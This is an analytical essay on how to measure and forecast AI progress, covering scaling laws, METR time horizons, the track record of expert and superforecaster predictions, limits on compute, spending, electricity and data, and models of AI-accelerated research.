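Developers have used rapidly growing amounts of computing power to make this progress. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord calculates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much training compute as the model before it. He cites estimates that training compute had grown fourfold a year, while better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three a year. Together, these estimates imply twelvefold annual growth in what researchers call effective compute.

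The gains look much smaller on the usual technical measures. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's error to the resources used to train it. In a 2020 paper by OpenAI, the error in predicting text fell with compute C as

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Halving the error therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that increase takes about five and a half years.

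On other tests the returns are logarithmic. Ord points to OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy on a difficult high-school mathematics contest, where each multiplication of compute added roughly the same number of percentage points. If the score is y = a + b·ln C, and compute grows exponentially as C = C₀·e^(gt), then

y = (a + b·ln C₀) + b·g·t

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score. If compute grows fourfold a year, the score rises by about 6 points every year, so exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. If compute instead grew each year by a fixed amount equal to today's total, the next three years would add about 3, 1.8 and 1.2 points.

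This is the best argument for reading AI progress as linear, and it implies that steady gains depend on inputs that cannot keep multiplying. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord calls such gains "naturally time-limited" and suggests that the growth in inputs may be hiding weaknesses in how AI systems learn.

However, whether returns are diminishing also depends on the measure. A point of accuracy near the top of a test may be worth far more than one in the middle, and the table of steps shows how ever smaller gains in accuracy can keep doubling the length of task an AI can complete. Comparing the costs of successive doublings avoids this problem. If one doubling of the time horizon costs ten times as much as the last, developers will struggle to pay for many more, whether or not every doubling adds the same amount of capability.

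Small gains in accuracy can also push an AI past the point where it becomes very useful in practice. If any error ruins a job of 100 steps, an AI that gets 99 per cent of steps right completes the job 37 per cent of the time, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right completes it 90 per cent of the time. A customer might pay nothing for the first and a great deal for the second, although their accuracy per step differs by less than one percentage point.

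OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes a broader version of this argument in *Three Observations*. He says that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value of linear gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. The blog post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* more tentatively suggests that logarithmic returns probably limit the widespread use of expensive models, but would matter less if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The post leaves open whether such thresholds exist.

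Computing has produced useful progress this inefficiently before. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It attributed at least half of the improvement in these fields to computing power, counting the changes in algorithms needed to use it. Each added unit of computing had only a tiny effect, but computing power had grown by 38 to 145 per cent a year since 1990, depending on the field. Progress can therefore continue for decades despite poor returns per unit, as long as the inputs keep growing. The value of the results in these fields did not necessarily grow exponentially.

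### Revenue and real research tasks

Revenue has a true zero and equal units, so a company's revenue can literally double. It is a good measure of what customers will pay, but it also depends on prices, competition and how many people have heard of the product. A company can double its revenue without improving its AI, or lose customers to a cheaper rival despite improving it greatly, so exponential growth in revenue doesn't establish exponential growth in capability.

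Success on a company's own work is a more direct measure of capability. Naam interprets results on OpenAI's research tasks as showing much slower growth than the benchmarks do. OpenAI reports that success on its tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. But the growth rate this implies for the time horizon depends on the curve used to convert success rates into time horizons.

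If a typical task takes three hours, a constant hazard rate gives a 50 per cent horizon of 1.4 hours in March and 2.7 hours in October, a doubling time of about seven and a half months. A Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 gives 0.9 and 2.5 hours, a doubling time of about four and a half months. The same two percentages are compatible with either METR's original doubling time or one close to its recent, faster one. Success rates on tasks of several lengths would narrow down the doubling time.

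### Which claims need an interval scale

Many statements about AI progress can be true or false without an interval scale of capability. They differ in what they require:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The new model is more capable than the old one | A measure that puts models in the right order |
| Capability is growing at a constant, rising or falling rate | An interval scale of capability |
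| AI is twice as capable as last year | An interval scale with a true zero |
| The time horizon on METR's tasks has doubled | Reliable human times for those tasks |
| AI will complete half of all 48-hour tasks of a given kind by a certain date | A test of such tasks and a trend to extend |

The date on which AI crosses a threshold is the same on a linear or a logarithmic scale. If the time horizon reaches 48 hours in a certain month, its logarithm reaches the logarithm of 48 hours in the same month. People can therefore disagree about whether progress is "really" exponential and still make the same forecast about which jobs AI will be able to do and when.

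The axis can still influence a forecast by making one curve seem natural to extend. The horizon was about 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A straight line through these values in hours adds 9 hours every six months and reaches 48 hours in February 2028. A straight line through their logarithms quadruples the horizon every six months and reaches 48 hours in August 2026. For September 2026, the first line predicts about 22 hours and the second about 60. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, a work week of about 40 hours, is between the two.

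Two models are too few to show whether progress follows a straight line in hours or in the logarithm of hours. In METR's longer record, an exponential fitted the time horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line in hours did. This is a good reason to use the logarithm when forecasting dates, even for someone who doubts that it measures capability.

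## Whether forecasters have underestimated AI progress

Most published forecasts of AI come from people's judgement, not from a fitted curve. Since 2021, several organisations have asked AI experts and skilled forecasters to predict numbers and dates, and enough time has passed to score many of their answers. Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. Forecasts of AI's economic and social effects have been wrong in both directions, some too high and others too low. Forecasts of general AI cannot be scored yet.

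### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest to forecast AI performance on four benchmarks. The best model at the time scored 6.9 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, and the result was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 per cent and the result was 67.5 per cent. The result was below the forecast on only one benchmark, a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

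Forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI experts were even further off than the professional forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, found the opposite ranking in a tournament it ran in 2022. The 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to four AI outcomes that later occurred:

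| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models raised all the scores together, so the four outcomes are not independent and are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen.

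The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025 it asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. Later problem sets may be harder, but FRI will resolve the question at 33 per cent or more.

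The 2026 forecast was therefore too low, although the test is small. A reader commented that it had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. Five out of 15 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 15 to 58 per cent for the model's underlying success rate. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53 per cent. Todd, a member of the panel, had forecast 23 per cent for the end of 2026.

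In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts, superforecasters and the public how long METR's 80 per cent time horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This was above the public's median forecast and close to the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

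The year-end value is likely to be much higher. Claude Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon was about five times its 80 per cent horizon. GPT-6 Astra's 50 per cent horizon is reported to be a work week. If the same ratio holds, its 80 per cent horizon is nearly eight hours, more than twice the experts' median forecast. This is a rough estimate based on a second-hand figure.

Forecasters may have underestimated AI progress most in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of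 them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the solution, and doing so could take years.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who already expected rapid progress did better on benchmarks. At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the year from 421 people, recruited mostly through X and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

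| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
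| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Respondents had some help, because a few weeks after the survey opened, its organisers added new results to the questions, such as OpenAI o3's record score of 24 per cent on FrontierMath.

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress at times. Some respondents predicted a score close to 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, arguing that scores climb quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the project's staff, who expect very rapid progress, had their worst results on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench because their predictions were too high. Respondents who expected human-level machines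 by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected them later.

### Revenue, jobs and public opinion

The same 421 people underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about technology threefold. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel also underestimated revenue. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it reached $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high.

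LEAP panellists mostly expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Todd adds that they were right to expect no large effects on GDP and employment by now.

Some famous forecasts about work and general ability were much too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, marks four of its five settled forecasts as missed. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. The site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, so its 20 per cent success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies have been only slightly too optimistic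 over the last 18 months. He says most things they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

Revenue and employment also depend on regulation and on how fast firms reorganise, so forecasts of them can be too high or too low. Forecasts of other technologies also miss in both directions. In FRI's tournament, participants who underestimated AI progress overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air. Domain experts expected 600,000 tonnes in 2024 and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual amount was about 10,000. A habit of extending trends too slowly would not explain that overestimate.

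### AI 2027 and the Metaculus medians

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. The project first graded actual progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75 per cent. Todd gives a range of 70 to 90 per cent, citing one of the project's 2026 updates.

The scenario places AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months, until around March 2028. At 75 per cent, it would arrive in late 2027. This conversion assumes a constant pace, although progress in the scenario speeds up as AI automates research.

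The grades show that progress was slower than in the scenario, but not that it was slower than the forecasters expected. They presented the scenario as the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project reported that its expected dates had moved slightly earlier.

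Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a long-running question about when general AI will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median forecast was 50 years away in 2020 and was 2033 in February 2026, two years later than the median in February 2025. By July 2026 it was October 2032. The median on a separate question about "weakly general AI", which sets easier conditions, also moved later between 2025 and 2026 and was August 2028 in July 2026.

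These movements are changes of opinion and can't yet be called errors, because neither question has resolved. The shift to later dates between 2025 and 2026 would be a correction if general AI arrives in 2033, but a mistake if it arrives in 2028. Other groups have moved towards earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task fell by 13 years between two surveys a year apart, to 2047. In the later survey, the median date for the full automation of labour, a similar-sounding milestone, was 2116.

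The LEAP experts' median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. FRI defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 50 per cent chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Nobody can yet determine which group was closest, because the forecasts use three different definitions and the outcome is not yet known.

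### Schrittwieser's essay

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote the best-known recent complaint that people misunderstand exponentials, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" (September 2025). He compares reactions to AI with the first weeks of COVID-19, when a pandemic was clear from the case numbers but many people treated it as remote. He argues that people now see AI make mistakes and conclude that it will never do the job, although its abilities have grown steadily for years. His evidence comes from METR's time horizons and GDPval, OpenAI's test of work tasks from 44 occupations. He bases three dated predictions on these trends.

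| Prediction | Score so far |
|---|---|
| By mid-2026, models can work on their own for a full eight-hour day | Correct for METR's 50% horizon (about 12 hours in February, 16 or more in May); wrong for the 80% horizon (about 3 hours) |
| Before the end of 2026, at least one model matches human experts across many industries | Correct on GDPval; disputable for whole jobs |
| By the end of 2027, models frequently outperform experts on many tasks | Open |

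The eight-hour prediction was close to a plain extrapolation. At METR's original doubling time, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's three hours to eight by June 2026. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that judges rated GPT-5.2's work on GDPval at least as good as a professional's in 70.9 per cent of comparisons. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and end with a single product, which leaves out much of what employees do.

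Critics respond that this kind of extrapolation lacks a causal explanation. Epidemiologists knew why cases doubled and could estimate how many people were left to infect, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress. For example, revenue at the three companies in the AI Digest survey grew 4.8-fold in a year, and at that rate it would exceed the present output of the world economy in a little over five years. Something must change before then, but the chart does not show what. Marcus's objection to METR's graph, that succeeding half the time on software tasks is not general competence, also applies to the first prediction.

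Schrittwieser's record is good so far, but two successes within 15 months are weak evidence about 2030. They also don't establish his diagnosis that people misunderstand exponential growth, because people can forecast too little progress for other reasons.

### Would extending the trend have done better?

The experts forecast exponential growth in the 80 per cent time horizon, but at too slow a rate. They expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months, METR's original long-run rate. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours, and doubling every 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024, would have given about 11. A forecaster who extended the recent trend would probably have beaten the experts.

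Todd gives this as a main reason for his own forecasting errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster rate and the earlier, slower one. By 2026 he was predicting an 80 per cent horizon of six hours for the end of the year.

For later years, the experts' answers imply a sharp slowdown. They gave even odds that the 80 per cent horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If it rose from 1.5 hours to 3.4 during 2026 and then kept adding hours at the same rate, it would get there in 2028. The median forecast was therefore slower than linear growth, so linear thinking cannot explain it. The experts may have expected obstacles, or may not have checked whether their answers were consistent.

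The LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts look more like linear thinking. The best score was about 7 per cent, and the experts expected it to rise by 7 percentage points in the first year and then by about 5 a year until 2030. Todd admits he made a similar error when he did not fully appreciate that going from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10 to 20. But experts who thought the remaining problems were exceptionally hard could have made the same forecasts, a possibility excluded in the laboratory experiments on growth. The forecasts cannot be fairly tested against extrapolation, because the benchmark had almost no history and its problems change every quarter.

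MATH was equally new in 2021, but Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created it, published an extrapolation. They calculated that if accuracy kept rising with model size as it had so far, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to score 40 per cent. A year later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3 per cent with 540 billion parameters. The extrapolation was far less accurate than the predictions of Steinhardt's forecasters, because better training methods changed the relationship between model size and accuracy.

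Extrapolation would also have underestimated revenue. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey doubled or tripled the latest figure they were given, which was out of date. Even tripling the correct starting value of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far short of the actual $30.4 billion.

The clearest success for extrapolation comes from forecasting itself. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the accuracy of AI models and superforecasters on questions about future events. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* extended the trend in the models' error as a straight line and projected that the models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent range from December 2025 to January 2028. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted that this would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen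 one to two. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that when LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on this benchmark, the median answers were 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public.

In July 2026, FRI reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so the models are being compared with a human benchmark that hasn't been updated since. FRI planned a new human round for the autumn. FRI's results also suggest a tie more than a win, so the panel's question about beating superforecasters may still be open. Even so, the straight-line forecast of linear progress was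 closer than most of the human forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run one broader comparison, on the 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that have resolved. Individual participants did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even their median forecast did not beat it. But many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that did not happen, which favours such a rule. The questions also covered climate technology and weapons, and FRI gives no separate result for AI. Testing the rule on AI would require benchmarks with several years of comparable scores before the forecast date, and most of the benchmarks that surprised the experts were too new to have them.

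## How to judge a trend that is still running

A forecaster has to judge a running trend before there is enough data to determine its shape. The following procedure relies on information available at that point.

1. Name the quantity and the threshold that matters. People can compare forecasts only if they are predicting the same event, and a vague target lets a forecaster claim success whatever happens.
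2. Check whether the scale has a built-in ceiling. A forecaster who skips this step may mistake the end of a test for the end of progress.
3. List what drives the growth and what would stop each driver, with dates. Early data cannot show where an S-curve will flatten, so evidence about the ceiling has to come from outside the curve. This step keeps people from extending a line past a known limit, and from announcing a plateau that nothing would cause.
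4. Compare rival curves out of sample. A flexible curve nearly always fits the past better than a simple one, but it may forecast worse.
5. Give each remaining curve a weight, meaning the probability that it is right. Betting on one curve makes a forecast look far more certain than it is.
6. Write down in advance which results would change the weights. Otherwise the forecaster can explain away almost any result.

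### The quantity and its scale

The question "When will AI do a month of work?" is too vague to forecast. METR counts a work-month as 167 hours, so a forecaster could instead predict when an AI's 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks like METR's will reach 167 hours.

The wording matters because a single success can seem to settle the question. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, which Epoch AI believes would take a human engineer weeks. METR estimated the same model's time horizon at 12 hours. Both can be right, because a time horizon describes typical performance across many tasks and the toolkit was only one. Rewriting an existing program may also be easier than designing a new one. The right threshold also depends on the decision. For example, an employer who cannot check an AI's work needs a success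 rate far above 50 per cent.

Because the time horizon has no ceiling, it can overstate progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares it to the average time a machine runs between failures. As reliability approaches 100 per cent, that time goes to infinity, even though the machine has become only slightly more reliable. Likewise, an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI never fails at tasks like METR's. The AI could still be bad at learning on the job or at creative work.

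### What drives AI progress and what would slow it

Developers improve AI mainly by using more compute and finding better algorithms. The table gives rough dates for the limits on each driver.

| Driver | Recent growth | What would slow it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at the leading labs | About 4× a year | They already use most of the world's AI chips | About 2028–2031 |
| Spending on data centres | 70–84% a year | Investors and lenders hold back | Possibly from 2027 |
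| Length of training runs | 1.4× a year | Waiting for better chips and algorithms pays more | About 2027 (90% interval 2025–2029) |
| Electricity | About 3× a year at OpenAI | Too few power plants and grid connections | Probably after 2030 |
| Training data | Not known | Developers run out of suitable material | About 2029–2035, or later with synthetic data |
| Algorithms | About 3× a year | Ideas get harder to find, or experiments get scarcer | No date |

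The leading labs have been able to outgrow the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled annually through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent of the total and these rates continue. After t years their share is

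20% · (4/3)^t

which is 40 per cent after 2.4 years and 80 per cent after 4.8. Beyond that, they can hardly grow faster than the industry. If other large labs expand as quickly, the room runs out sooner. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative.

The industry could speed up instead, but only at enormous cost. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the labs have used up their room to expand, quadrupling compute every year would mean more than doubling this investment every year. Doubling it annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks the industry could afford this only if economic growth accelerated dramatically.

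Capital spending is still growing fast. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late.

The money for this is getting tighter. Google, Meta and Amazon had free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from plus $36.4 billion a year before, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Alphabet then lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day, as Love and Soper (2026) report in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*.

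LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion of capital spending in 2027, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. That is roughly 60 per cent more spending than the four companies plan for 2026, though the bank may be counting more companies. Spending would still grow exponentially, but more slowly. Spending is also the driver that could stop most abruptly, since investors can change their minds in a week, while a power plant takes years to build.

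Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will expand in stages, seeing what each one earns before deciding on the next, rather than risk a thousandfold expansion at once. Each stage takes longer as the sums grow. A lab can rent chips almost immediately and buy them in about half a year, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and investment on the scale of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to 2035.

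So far OpenAI has not slowed down in this way. Epoch AI had put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at 2.2-fold a year, but the company expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. The longest delays in Epoch AI's list apply to projects larger than that, so the argument may still be right.

Developers have also gained compute by training each model for longer, and this has a limit that one can calculate. Suppose a lab must release a model on a fixed date and cannot change its chips or algorithms once training starts. If chips and algorithms together improve at a rate g, a run of length L has to start with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL). Its useful compute is therefore proportional to

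L · e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3-fold a year and the improvement in chips per dollar at 1.35-fold. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 a year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If training compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year, it will grow only 3.2-fold once runs stop getting longer, unless labs make up the difference with more chips.

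Electricity and chip production look less restrictive for now. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts on current trends, and efforts to expand supply will probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. OpenAI's data centres had a combined 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The report estimates that chip production could support training runs 100,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, while current growth requires runs only 10,000 times as large. Both conclusions assume that investment continues.

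Some parts of the chip supply are much tighter than others. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites evidence that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging capacity in 2025, and about the same share of high-bandwidth memory. Packaging joins processors and memory into one unit. The same companies used only about 12 per cent of the advanced processor chips. AI companies can still take processor production away from makers of phones and laptops, but they need new factories to get more packaging and memory.

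The estimates for data are the least certain. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites an Epoch AI calculation that the available text, images, video and audio would support training runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² operations. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵. If training runs grow about 3.7-fold a year, which is the rate implied by 10,000-fold growth between 2023 and 2030, they will reach the lower limit around 2029 and the upper one around 2035. Much of the data may be poor, in which case they would reach the limits sooner.

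Synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves, could push the dates back. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects developers to overcome the shortage by using synthetic data and by training on more than text. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that the supply of new data may not keep up, and lists this among the frictions that could end the present approach. It recommends building models that predict when each input will run out.

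### What slower compute growth would do to the time horizon

Whether a limit on compute also limits algorithms matters a great deal, because algorithms have no dated limit of their own. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that it does, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A:

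Y = F(A·C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Since compute and time horizons both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that

growth rate of time horizon = c · growth rate of compute

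with c constant. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The 50 per cent horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80 per cent horizon reaches it seven years late. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the growth comes after the slowdown.

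The evidence for a constant c is limited. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years have growth rates in a fixed ratio, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, the time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line, and one common slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the families. The line flattened a little at the top, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

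Their dates also start from METR's old seven-month doubling time, which now looks too slow. The proportional rule can still be useful with newer numbers. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months while compute quadruples every year. If compute growth then slows to threefold a year, the doubling time lengthens to five months, and if it slows to twofold, to eight months. Even then the horizon keeps growing exponentially. Epoch AI also expects no sudden stop, because flat spending would still add chips every year. Given these drivers, a gradual lengthening of the doubling time from about 2027 seems more likely than a low ceiling.

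### Feedback from AI research

AI systems that speed up AI research would bend the curve upward. Whitfill and colleagues rule out the strongest form of this effect by assuming, in their main model, that only compute limits research on algorithms. If skilled labour also limits it, AI can supply that labour, and better AI then produces still better AI. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic attributed most of the company's faster progress to AI itself, which is some evidence that this feedback has begun.

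Ord's paper, from August 2026, asks what shape such growth would take. Economists often model it as

dA/dt = k·A^r

where A is some measure of AI capability. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and A becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord objects that this equation treats improvement as continuous, although labs improve AI in steps. They have to design, train and test each system before it can help with the next. He calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

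An old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why the generation time matters. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. But suppose that no cycle can be shorter than three months, because factories and experiments take time. The first four doublings are over after three years and nine months, and from then on speed doubles every three months. That is extremely fast but only exponential. Ord proves that growth to infinity on a finite date is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, which he considers highly unlikely.

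He finds the following sequence plausible:

- Human researchers do the work, and capability grows exponentially.
- AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls, so growth is superexponential.
- The generation time reaches its minimum, and capability grows exponentially again, but faster than before.
- Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The whole path is an S-curve that bends upward early on. The ceiling might come from computer hardware, the present kind of neural network or a lack of data, so growth could stop well short of the greatest possible intelligence.

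A forecaster who sees growth speeding up therefore cannot conclude that it will explode. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after. If this continues, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), which is superexponential but finite at every date. He also shows that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether an explosion is under way, because later growth can outweigh anything seen so far. He recommends that labs report their generation times, a driver of growth that the capability curve does not include.

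### Lindy's law for an unexplained trend

Scott Alexander writes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. For trends that nobody understands, he suggests defaulting to Lindy's law, which predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

The rule follows if the present is equally likely to be any point in the trend's life. Let t be its age and T its total length. The fraction already over, t/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if T is less than t + s, which means that t/T is greater than t/(t + s). The probability of this is

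1 − t/(t + s)

AI's rapid progress is about seven years old if one counts from 2019. The formula gives a 22 per cent chance (1 − 7/9) that it ends within two years and a 50 per cent chance that it ends within seven, so the median remaining time is seven years. The average is infinite because the formula leaves a small chance that the trend lasts extremely long.

The main objection is that the formula assumes a particular distribution of lifetimes, known as a Pareto distribution. Alexander states this assumption and admits that he does not know what it would mean for AI. Other distributions give other answers:

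- In a steeper Pareto distribution, the chance of surviving is the square of t/(t + s). The chance of ending within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40 per cent.
- If the trend has the same chance of ending every year, its age carries no information. With an average life of five years, the chance of ending within two is 33 per cent at any age.
- If trends of this kind have a typical lifespan, an old one is closer to its end. Nobody expects a 90-year-old to live to 180.

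Trends that use up a limited supply, such as the leading labs' growing share of the world's AI chips, belong in the last group. The answer also depends on what one counts as the trend. The faster growth in time horizons since 2024 is less than three years old, and the formula gives a three-year-old trend a 40 per cent chance of changing within two years. Alexander applies the rule to any change of shape, not only to slowdowns.

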